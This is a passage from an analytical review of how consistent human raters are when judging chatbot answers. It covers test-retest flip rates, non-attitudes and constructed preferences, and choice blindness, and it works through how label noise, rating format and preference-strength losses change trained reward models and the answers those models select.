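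Even pure guessing looks fairly consistent on this measure. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six to ten answers would depart from their most common answer only about 34% to 38% of the time, because whichever side came up more often counts as their usual answer. A figure of 20% is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing.

People changed their answers more often on comparisons with more trade-offs. In the easiest pair, seven of the eight facts about the patients favored one of them, while in the hardest, four facts favored each. People were also less consistent when the two options were close by their own standards, as estimated from their other answers.

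Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had run a smaller version with up to ten sessions. In their second study, 82 people answered three comparisons on which nearly everybody agreed and three that divided people. The divisive ones appear in the last three rows:

| Comparison | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers matching the person's own usual choice |
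|---|---|---|
| Three easy comparisons | 99% or more | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Divisive comparison 1 | 63% | 85.8% |
| Divisive comparison 2 | 53% | 86.4% |
| Divisive comparison 3 | 72% | 87.9% |

Answers to Comparison 2 split almost evenly, but most raters stayed with the same choice. If each rater had chosen at random, only about 59% of their 20 answers would have matched their more frequent choice. An even split can therefore come from raters who disagree with each other, even if few of them are undecided. A developer who sees a 53 to 47 split with only one answer per rater can't tell whether the raters disagree or are undecided.

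Accidental clicks don't account for much of the remaining inconsistency. After each choice, people had to confirm it or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

### Retests of labels

Retests in other kinds of labeling show that consistency can vary widely with the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an expert marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which repeat the same formulas. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) retested one person who assigned topics to news articles. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how similar two chatbot answers were. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labeled each episode's function in the story, such as "disruption"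 or "return".

| Task | Who repeated it | Agreement with own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of Latin phrases | One expert | 99.3% to 100% |
| Topics of news articles | One person | Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 |
| Similarity of two answers, from 1 to 5 | Eight people | 67% to 79% identical scores |
| Where an episode begins | One expert | Kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 |
| What function an episode has | The same expert | Kappa of 0.17 to 0.29 |

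The figures use different measures, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Raters seem less consistent when the task leaves more to interpretation. The near-perfect Latin result may also have another cause. The annotator was correcting an existing analysis, and software that proposes the same analysis each time could make the corrections more uniform.

Shvets's comparison is better controlled, since the same person made both kinds of judgement about the same texts at the same intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert had invented the seven labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain why the expert's labelling changed. But the comparison covers only one person and three myths.

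In Qiu and colleagues' study, people rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately. They agreed with each other much less about meaning (alpha of 0.33, against 0.61 for form), but individual raters were at least as consistent about meaning as about form. When they rated items a second time, they gave exactly the same score in 19 of 24 cases for meaning and 18 of 24 for form, and no score changed by more than one point. They rated the repeated items within the same session, with as few as 12 items in between, so they may have remembered their earlier scores.

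These raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. Nobody has yet published a comparable retest in which hundreds of people choose between the same chatbot answers several times.

### General wishes after two years

People seem much more consistent when they describe what they want from a chatbot in general. When they joined PRISM in 2023, participants wrote two to five sentences about how an AI model should behave. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them their own statements in 2025, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Although 46.8% edited it, the average change was only about 121 characters.

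In the meantime, the share of participants who used a chatbot daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. A wish for personalized guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common in their statements, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

The 92% doesn't measure retest agreement either, because people read their old answer before saying whether they still held it. Agreeing with an old answer is easier than giving it again unprompted, and people may want to look consistent. A better test would ask them to write a new answer before showing them the old one.

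A rater's individual choices can change even if their general preferences are stable. Someone who said in both years that they wanted accurate, brief answers might choose the more accurate of two answers on Monday and the briefer one on Thursday, because that preference doesn't specify which quality matters more.

### What a flip rate can reveal

A retest agreement of 68% can arise in very different ways. Suppose that on every pair, a rater has a mild preference and picks the favored response 80% of the time. The rater gives the same answer twice with probability

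$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Now suppose instead that the rater has a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the other 64%. The coin gives the same result twice half the time, so the retest agreement is

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

Asking a third time doesn't help. If a rater picks A with probability $p$, the chance of two identical answers is $1 - 2p(1-p)$ and the chance of three is $1 - 3p(1-p)$. Both depend only on $p(1-p)$, so once we know the retest agreement, the share of pairs with three identical answers follows automatically. It is 52% in both cases. The cases start to separate with a fourth answer:

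| | 80–20 lean on every pair | Fixed on 36%, coin flips on 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, both the same | 68% | 68% |
| Three answers, all the same | 52% | 52% |
| Four answers, all the same | 41% | 44% |
| Four answers, split two and two | 15% | 24% |
| Ten answers, all the same | 11% | 36% |

The even splits are more informative than the unanimous answers. With a retest agreement of 68% and four answers per pair, a developer who counted even splits would need roughly 150 pairs for an 80% chance of telling the two cases apart. Counting only unanimous answers would take about 2,300 pairs.

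Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions often enough to test roughly whether some people answer more consistently than others. On the comparison that divided people most evenly, the average person matched their own usual choice 86.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points between people. If everyone were equally consistent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 to 11 points. If some people always gave the same answer and the rest chose at random, it would be about 19 or 20. The observed figure falls in between, which suggests that people differ in consistency but don't divide neatly into those two groups.

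This assumes that a rater's lean stays the same between sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. Random variation alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so the way some people decide seems to change over time. Raters may therefore agree with their earlier answers more often after three days than after three months.

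A flip rate also leaves out the direction of the changes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does not report whether most changes were towards or away from the personalized answers. If half went each way, the overall result would be the same on both occasions, but if all 24 went away from personalization, a developer who collected the data three days later would have reached a different conclusion about whether people like it.

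Retest agreement also depends on whether the order of the responses changes between repeats. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response will have perfect agreement if the order stays the same and none if the researchers swap it. Qiu and colleagues and both kidney studies changed the order, which makes their figures easier to interpret.

### The limit on predicting a rater

Inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict a rater's answers. In the 80–20 case, the best possible predictor always picks the favored response and is right 80% of the time. In the coin-flip case, it is always right on the fixed pairs and right half the time on the others, so it is right 68% of the time overall.

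These are the two extremes for any rater whose retest agreement is 68%. For each pair, let $q$ measure how strongly the rater leans, from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for a fixed preference, so that the rater picks the favored response with probability $(1+q)/2$. Then the retest agreement $a$ and the best possible accuracy $c$ are

$$a = \frac{1 + \text{mean}(q^2)}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{1 + \text{mean}(q)}{2}$$

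Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than $q$ itself, and the mean of $q$ can't exceed the square root of the mean of $q^2$. It follows that

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

For $a = 0.68$, this gives a limit between 68% and 80%. Given the uncertainty in the 68%, the limit could be anywhere from about 57% to 88%.

The highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting a rater's answers is at least the rater's retest agreement, which is how often they give the same answer when asked again. A good model can predict a rater's next answer better than their previous answer does, because the previous answer was partly noise.

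In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the reward model predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the retest agreement of 73.9%. By the formula above, that agreement puts the limit on accuracy between 74% and 85%, so the model may have little room left to improve or as much as 12 points. The 73.9% comes from only 46 comparisons and counts any switch to a tie as a change, although the model only had to predict winners. The model also had to predict the preferences of people it had not trained on, so differences in taste would have lowered its accuracy too.

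Kirk and colleagues also used consistency as a benchmark, but they measured how often people's favorites in ratings matched their favorites in rankings (68.8%), not how often people gave the same answer later. This figure isn't comparable with the 68.0% from the three-day retest, because a chance match is less likely with four models than with two responses. When GPT-4o played the participants and read their actual conversations, it picked the same favorite as they did in 40.1% of cases, well short of the limit set by people's own consistency, wherever exactly that limit lies.

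There is some direct evidence that inconsistent people are harder to predict. In the kidney study, models made 5% to 16% more errors on people whose answers and ways of deciding were both unstable than on people for whom both were stable. Errors on the unstable group also grew over time.

The limit applies to predicting one answer from one rater. Most reward models learn from combined answers, and whether adding raters makes those more predictable depends on why raters change their answers. If each rater has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular response in every pair, the majority of three raters chooses it 90% of the time, and with many more raters the majority becomes almost perfectly predictable. If all raters choose at random on the same 64% of pairs and answer the rest consistently, the best predictor is still right only 68% of the time, however many raters vote. A developer who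 knows only that raters repeat 68% of their answers can't tell whether paying for more raters would help.

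## What a changed answer says about the preference behind it

Suppose a rater picks answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, with the same prompt, screen and instructions. The rater may have skimmed one of the answers, or may slightly prefer A and pick it most of the time. They may have been thinking about accuracy on Monday and tone on Thursday. Or they may have no preference and picked one because the form required it.

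A developer should respond differently in each case. More answers will reveal a weak preference, but they reveal nothing if the rater has none. A flip rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the developer has to look at which answers change and how:

| Explanation | Which answers should change | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Easy and hard pairs alike | More changes among people who rush |
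| A weak but real lean | Mostly close pairs | The same answer wins most repeats, whatever the form |
| A preference constructed from context | Pairs where different qualities favor different answers | Changes follow the wording, layout or previous question |
| No preference | Pairs the rater knows or cares little about | An even split over many repeats, and "don't know" if the form allows it |

Economists describe a weak lean with a random utility model. Each answer has a fixed value to the rater plus a random amount that changes each time, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. Bradley-Terry is one such model. Under it, if a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, A's score is higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

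A constructed preference can produce the same 75%. If a rater picks A whenever the form mentions accuracy first and B whenever it mentions tone first, and three quarters of the forms mention accuracy first, the rater will pick A 75% of the time. If the developer reversed the mix of forms, the figure would fall to 25%.

### Answers from people without opinions

The idea that people answer questions on which they have no opinion comes from research on voters. Ghafouri and colleagues trace it to the political scientist Philip Converse. His 1964 study used the answers of Americans who were asked the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

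People's answers matched their original ones about equally well after two years and after four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the match should have been worse after four. Converse concluded that a minority had fixed opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. For example, if 30% of people never change their answer and 70% flip a coin each time, 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65% will take the same side twice.

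This model almost perfectly fit the answers to a question about whether government or private companies should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than a fifth of voters had a real opinion on it. The fit was worse on other questions, where he thought a few people had really changed their minds. People who had brought up a topic themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it.

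Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead attributed inconsistent answers to vague questions, which even someone with a settled view may answer differently each time. Achen estimated how vague the questions were and concluded that this explained nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. In their summary of the dispute, Freeder, Lenz and Turney describe another position, that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. This is close to the idea of a constructed preference.

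The equal match between answers after two and four years doesn't settle the dispute, because people with fixed views answering vague questions would produce it too. Converse also had only three rounds of answers. When opinion is evenly split, it takes at least four rounds to distinguish a few people with firm views among many who answer at random from a group whose members each lean slightly toward one side or the other. The same minimum applies to a rater's repeated choices.

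Achen's argument is strong for chatbot ratings because a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" is vague. A rater could be sure that a reply is adequate but unsure whether that means 50 or 80. Choosing between two replies avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, but expect more non-attitudes when the judgement is abstract, unfamiliar or about values.

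### Sorting 44 changed scores

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four categories, which they see as running from no signal to a strong one. They applied them to the 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart:

| Category | Meaning | What to do with the answer | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
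| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or misuses the form | Fix the form or screen raters | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps still unsettled | Train on it | 1 (2%) |

These categories only partly match the four explanations. Inattention counts as a measurement artifact, but a weak preference could be either constructed or genuine.

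In the most striking example of a non-attitude, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no plausible preference could produce such different scores for a greeting. One of their examples of a constructed preference is a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The rater could have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other. In one example of an artifact, the chatbot only repeated the user's question, and the rater scored that reply 47 and 1.

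The researchers coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging the reply conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They then chose a category by judgement, without a fixed formula. They don't report whether a second person would have chosen the same categories, and they acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

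A bigger problem is that the category depends mostly on the text and hardly at all on the rater. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, counted as non-attitudes, as did 7 of the 8 factual ones, but none of the other 18 did. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that the categories capture a real distinction, but their definition of a non-attitude already requires content that gives people no basis for a preference. The 57% therefore mainly reflects the sample, in which 26 of the 44 exchanges were generic or factual.

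Pleasantries are probably overrepresented, because a chatbot is more likely to repeat itself word for word after "Hello" than after a question about divorce. Even if the 44 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 57% would be about 42% to 71%. The scores don't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences either. The average gaps were 36.5 and 33.1 points, respectively, and the researchers concede that extreme cases of the two can look identical.

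PRISM also contains evidence that people can have steady views about greetings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that when someone scored identical replies, usually ones that different models had given to the same prompt, the median gap between the scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. At least three quarters of the gaps were 6.25 points or less, so at most a quarter could have reached Ghafouri and colleagues' 15-point threshold. One person scored three identical replies to "hello" at 97, 93 and 97, presumably because all three seemed fine.

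Raters can match scores more easily when the replies are on the same screen, so this doesn't measure how stable their opinions are over time. But some of Ghafouri and colleagues' 44 cases may also have come from a single screen. If so, a 50-point gap between identical replies suggests trouble with the slider more than a change of mind.

### Changed scores for reworded prompts

The categories are also hard to separate in the other dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a request for help with trafficking children was the example for 100. Raters placed everything in between according to their own values.

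When someone gave very different scores to two versions of the same request, Ghafouri and colleagues called it a constructed preference. When someone gave a clearly lower score to the more harmful of two prompts, they called it a non-attitude. But a person who clicks at random would do both. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance of a gap above 30 points is

$$(1 - 0.30)^2 = 0.49$$

and the chance of scoring the more harmful prompt at least 15 points lower is

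$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.15)^2 = 0.36$$

Random clicking would count as a constructed preference on about half of the reworded pairs and as a non-attitude on about a third of the others.

The direction of the changes is more informative. In a pair of prompts about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). The changes mostly canceled out, as they would if people were unsure where the request belonged on the scale. In the pair about a nuclear reactor, 24% of people had gaps that large, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Ghafouri and colleagues put both pairs in the same category, although only the second shows the systematic shift that a wording effect should produce.

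Even the reactor pair may not show that raters responded only to wording. Li and colleagues had an AI model write eleven versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two per request. If the two reactor prompts came from the same original, the model had been told to make one more harmful than the other, so the raters may have noticed a real difference. Average human scores tended to rise with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59).

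### Carelessness and better noise models

One objection is that raters changed their answers because they weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that it varies with wording and content. This reply is only partly convincing. An attention check catches someone who is careless throughout, but not someone who stops reading carefully when they reach a greeting. In PRISM, the link between inconsistency and content also depends partly on how the researchers classified the cases.

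Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study gives a stronger answer. If people click at random on a share $\varepsilon$ of items, they depart from their usual choice about $\varepsilon/2$ of the time, whether the comparison is easy or hard. On the easy comparisons, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time, so $\varepsilon$ was at most about 2%. On the divisive ones, they did so 12% to 14% of the time, and random clicking can explain only about one percentage point of that. People may also have thought less carefully about hard comparisons, but that would be difficult to distinguish from a weak preference.

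The same reasoning applies to the 32% flip rate for chatbot answers. If all the changes were reversals, people would have to click at random on 40% of pairs for random clicking to explain them. They would then choose the wrong answer on one in five of the most obvious pairs, which a developer could easily check.

Another objection is that better statistical models can handle all of this without new categories. For example, a developer can extend Bradley-Terry by giving each rater $i$ a sensitivity $\beta_i$:

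$$P_i(A \text{ over } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta_i (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

In training, one answer changes the estimated score gap in proportion to

$$\beta_i\,(y - P_i)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if they chose B. A rater who chooses at random gets a $\beta_i$ near zero, so their answers have almost no influence. This does the same job as excluding non-attitudes, and the developer doesn't have to decide which answers they are.

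But $\beta_i$ measures how closely a rater follows the scores fitted to all raters. Someone with firm but unusual tastes would also get a low value, and the model would give their answers little weight. To distinguish them from an inconsistent rater, the developer would have to ask the same rater again. The formula also can't correct for wording effects unless the data record which wording the rater saw, just as correcting for position bias requires knowing which response came first.

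Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar reply, arguing that the categories need different treatment: developers should exclude non-attitudes but rewrite questions that produce constructed preferences. They also argue that inconsistency skews the data rather than adding symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

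That evidence is weaker than it looks. The measure of consistency compares how much a person's scores vary within one topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and it doesn't use repeated questions. Someone who gives 10 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one therefore looks less consistent than someone who gives both 80. The prompts were written to range from harmless to harmful, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may have judged each prompt by its severity.

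The 18.6% also seems to combine the results of two filters. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their appendix that 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is about 11%, and the combined 28 is almost 19%.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another option. In Wu's experiment, 50 people rated chatbot responses and did not comment on 91% of the 200 swaps. This is close to the 87% in the original experiment, in which people chose between faces.

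Failing to object doesn't always mean failing to notice. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the manipulation although they had not objected to any of their four swaps. Their explanations also suggest that many people remembered something about their original choice. AI models sorted the 200 explanations by which response they seemed to describe, and Wu reports that all the classifications were then checked by hand:

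| What the explanation described | Cases |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) |
| The response the person had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The response shown in its place | 42 (21%) |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 (35.5%) |

Among the 111 explanations that were specific but didn't mention the swap, 62% matched the original choice. One person wrote that the response gave more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true only of the response they had originally picked. Someone who chose at random and then described whatever was on the page would not usually write this.

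The experiment shows that people often don't notice, or don't mention, that a form has recorded the wrong choice. This doesn't mean their original choices were arbitrary, because noticing a swap depends on remembering the text. A rater with good reasons for preferring A might forget its exact wording a moment later and find something to praise in B, while a rater who chose by coin flip might remember the text perfectly and object at once.

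Showing people the same pair again later would be a better test. If the order was shuffled, they would pick the same response about half the time if their choices were arbitrary, and more often if they had real preferences. Wu leaves this test to future work. The unswapped trials could serve as the baseline, because a swap may itself change what people prefer. Wu cites earlier research in which telling people they had chosen a particular face influenced their later choices between faces.

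Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is another reason to suspect that their preferences were weak. But they may also have had firm preferences that differed from those of the original raters. Half of the original project was about harmlessness, which someone asked only to pick the "better" response may not have considered.

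### Steady answers to a different question

A rater can also answer the same way every time without providing the information the developer wants. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical.

Suppose a user has just lost their job. Response A explains unemployment benefits and deadlines, and response B is sympathetic and asks how they are coping. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks A every time, and one who takes it to mean supportive picks B every time. Because each rater has perfect retest agreement, a developer might conclude that the two have different values and build a personalized model for each. But both might have picked A if the instructions had used the word "informative" instead of "helpful".

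Ratings can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose one person gives most chatbots about 80 and another gives them about 30. The second person may be a stricter judge, or the chatbots may serve them worse, for example because they know little about their country. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* acknowledges that its data can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Subtracting each person's average score would correct for strictness, but it would also remove any evidence that the chatbots serve some people worse.

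Survey researchers look for differences in interpretation with a method called differential item functioning. They compare people from different groups who answer most questions alike, and look for questions on which the groups still differ. They also interview people about how they understood a question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both methods, because repeating the question can't detect differences in interpretation.

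Comparing groups doesn't help if everyone misreads the question in the same way. If all the raters take "helpful" to mean "detailed", they will agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. The developer would have to look beyond the ratings, for example by asking raters to explain the criterion in their own words or checking whether the responses raters preferred helped users solve their problems.

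## How far these effects move the trained reward

A reward model learns from raters' answers, so anything that changes those answers can change the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the size of that change for a single pair.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, and a faulty form records 16% of all answers the wrong way round at random. A's recorded share is then

$$0.80 \times 0.84 + 0.20 \times 0.16 = 0.704$$

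and the learned score gap falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.704/0.296) = 0.87. The reward model is less confident, but it still puts A first. Random flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ turn any share $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, which stays on the same side of one half as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%.

Suppose a format adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response in every pair. If the longer response is really worse by 0.3, raters who would have chosen it 43% of the time choose it 55% of the time, and the reward model learns that it is better by 0.2. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

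If the longer response is worse by 2, the same format shrinks the gap to 1.5, and the shorter response still ranks higher. The 0.5 shift reverses the order only in pairs where the longer response is worse by less than 0.5. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the order reverses in 19% of pairs when the standard deviation is 1 and in 10% when it is 2.

### Selection can magnify a small lean

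In training, the reward model mostly scores answers that one chat model wrote to the same prompt, and these are often close in quality. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n selection, in which the chat model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose quality and length vary independently from answer to answer, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores an answer as its quality plus half its length. The best of 64 answers is then about 2.34 standard deviations above average on the combined score. On average, its quality and length are above average by

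$$\text{quality: } \frac{2.34}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 2.10, \qquad \text{length: } \frac{0.5 \times 2.34}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 1.05$$

Without the lean, the selected answers would have a quality of 2.34 and ordinary length. The lean reduces the quality gain by only a tenth but makes the answers a standard deviation longer. A developer who measured only quality would probably think training had gone well.

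### Rewards trained on ratings and on choices

Bansal and colleagues tested how the difference between ratings and choices affects the answers a reward model selects. They trained one reward model on about 24,600 ratings and another on about 46,500 comparisons, leaving out ties. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new prompts. Human judges compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and ties counted as half a win.

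When the judges chose between two answers, a randomly selected Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The picks of the rating-trained model won 39.2%, and those of the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When judges scored each answer separately, the advantage of training on comparisons vanished:

| How people judged the answers | Gain from the rating-trained model | Gain from the comparison-trained model |
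|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating one at a time | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Comparisons would have looked like better training data to a developer who tested with choices, but not to one who tested with ratings.

However, GPT-3.5 produced all the training labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much a reward model changes when human raters switch formats. The two sets of labels also differ in more than the response options, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to think step by step before giving a score but to print only its choice when making a comparison.

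The human results are also uncertain. If the judgements are independent, the 5.9-point advantage under choices is about two standard errors. The overall pattern, in which each reward model does better in its own format, is only about 1.6 standard errors from what chance would produce on average.

Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in several other tests, three of which are below. Each figure is a win rate against DaVinci-003, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. RoBERTa-Large is a smaller language model that they used as the reward model in place of Alpaca.

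| Test | Judged by choice: trained on ratings / comparisons | Judged by rating: trained on ratings / comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, best of 64 | 43.9% / 47.3% | 47.7% / 42.0% |
| The same, with ratings converted to comparisons | 45.0% / 47.3% | 46.0% / 42.0% |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected answers | 42.0% / 43.3% | 44.0% / 43.0% |

The second test gives the best evidence about the cause. Both reward models used the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss can't explain why each did better in its own format. The labels must have differed, even though converting the ratings had discarded more than half the pairs as ties.

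The third test is closer to what users would experience, because the fine-tuned model writes a single answer instead of having one selected from 64 answers. The differences in this test are about a point in each direction, which could easily be chance.

In all three, GPT-3.5 both labeled the training data and judged the results. If its ratings and choices depend on different qualities, a reward model trained on its ratings will do better when GPT-3.5 judges by rating. That would be a systematic shift in GPT-3.5's judgements. Only the human test, which is the weaker evidence, suggests that the shift carries over to people.

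### The same comparison with human labels

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings and on human pairwise choices, using the same prompts and responses for both. Among models trained from the same starting point, the best rating-based one scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the best pairwise one scored 92.7. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so chance can move a score near 93 by about half a point. For each model, they reported the version that scored highest on RewardBench, which probably raised both scores a little.

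They conclude that the format of the data doesn't matter much if training uses everything the raters recorded. But their data are only a weak test of this. The same people rated the two responses and then chose between them on one form, and the ratings and choices nearly matched. Reward models trained on such similar labels should get similar scores.

How the team handled disagreements between raters made a bigger difference than the format. Their reward model scored 93.7 when they left out the 10% of pairs on which raters had disagreed most. Putting those pairs back lowered the score to 92.7, and also averaging all the answers for each pair, instead of the three closest, lowered it to 92.3.

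Wang and colleagues also tested whether converted ratings could replace choices. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chat model directly on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. One version learned from the collected choices and the other from pairs inferred from the helpfulness ratings. AI judges scored the results on three benchmarks:

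| Benchmark | Before training | Converted ratings | Collected choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 8.22 | 8.61 | 8.66 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.1 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Arena Hard | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.8 |

The gaps on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard would be unlikely to arise by chance. But on RewardBench, reward models trained on the two kinds of pairs scored almost the same (92.9 and 93.7). A benchmark for reward models can therefore miss differences that appear in the chatbot.

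Converting ratings into choices drops every pair with equal scores, and the collected choices went through a separate filter. Both steps could affect the result even if raters had the same preferences in each format, so the test doesn't show that rating and choosing produce different preferences.

DPO also lowered the model's Arena Hard score, whichever labels it used. REINFORCE, an online reinforcement learning method, raised the score to 85.0 with a reward model built from both the ratings and the choices. Changing the training method therefore changed the score about six times as much as switching from converted ratings to choices.

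### When the loss uses the strength of a preference

Besides the scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by the strength $m$, Wang and colleagues tested a margin loss that Meta had used for Llama 2. It subtracts $m$, which runs from 1 to 3, from the score gap:

$$-\log\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)\big)$$

Suppose raters call one response much better than another, which is coded as 3, and the reward model already scores it higher by 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is high because it treats 3 as the gap the two scores should reach, although nobody told the raters that "much better" means three units of reward. The scaled loss only multiplies the ordinary loss by 3.

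On RewardBench, only the scaled loss beat the ordinary one. Chatbots trained with the DPO versions of the three losses scored 52.8 (ordinary), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled) on Arena Hard, so the extra information made no visible difference there.

Strength can also change which response the reward model prefers. If a share $s$ of raters choose A with strength $m_A$ and the rest choose B with strength $m_B$, and the developer trains on every answer, the scaled loss is smallest when

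$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{s\,m_A}{(1-s)\,m_B}$$

Suppose 60% of raters find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The ordinary loss gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The scaled loss gives B a reward 0.69 higher than A's, because each vote for B counts three times. The developer may want this if a strong preference reflects a large difference, but it is a problem if some raters simply use the strong options more.

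In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants compared pairs of interface designs on a four-option scale, and the share of answers in the two milder options ranged from 6% for one participant to 99.5% for another. If a strong answer has a weight of 3 and a mild one a weight of 1, the first person's average judgement counts almost three times as much as the second's. Raters of chatbot answers may vary less, especially if they have written definitions of each level, but a developer can check this before using the scaled loss.

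Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is also less affected by labeling mistakes, because raters make fewer of them when one response is clearly better. The three-day retest of chatbot preferences weakly supports this.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Adding deliberate errors to the labels is a cleaner way to measure how much a reward model depends on them. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the public Anthropic dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them, and trained two small reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base and Gemma-2-2B, on the result. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

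The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The accuracy of DeBERTa, which was about 67% with the original labels, barely moved at first:

| Share of labels flipped at random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, in points | 0.9 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| Pairs on which the model changed its choice | 11.3% | 20.4% | 43.7% |

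Wu warns that a developer who watches only accuracy would miss the damage to the reward gap. Accuracy can indeed hide the change, but a smaller gap isn't necessarily damage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, randomly flipping 15% of labels halves the gap for a 95–5 preference, and flipping 25% halves it for a near-even one. DeBERTa's gap halved at 16%, which the formula alone can roughly explain. Gemma's halved at 33%, outside that range, which suggests that model size or training details also matter.

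Halving every score would also leave the order of the answers unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the objective $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is highest when the model writes each answer with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a developer who halves $\beta$ along with the reward gets the same chatbot. The changed choices are the more worrying figure, because rescaling can't undo them.

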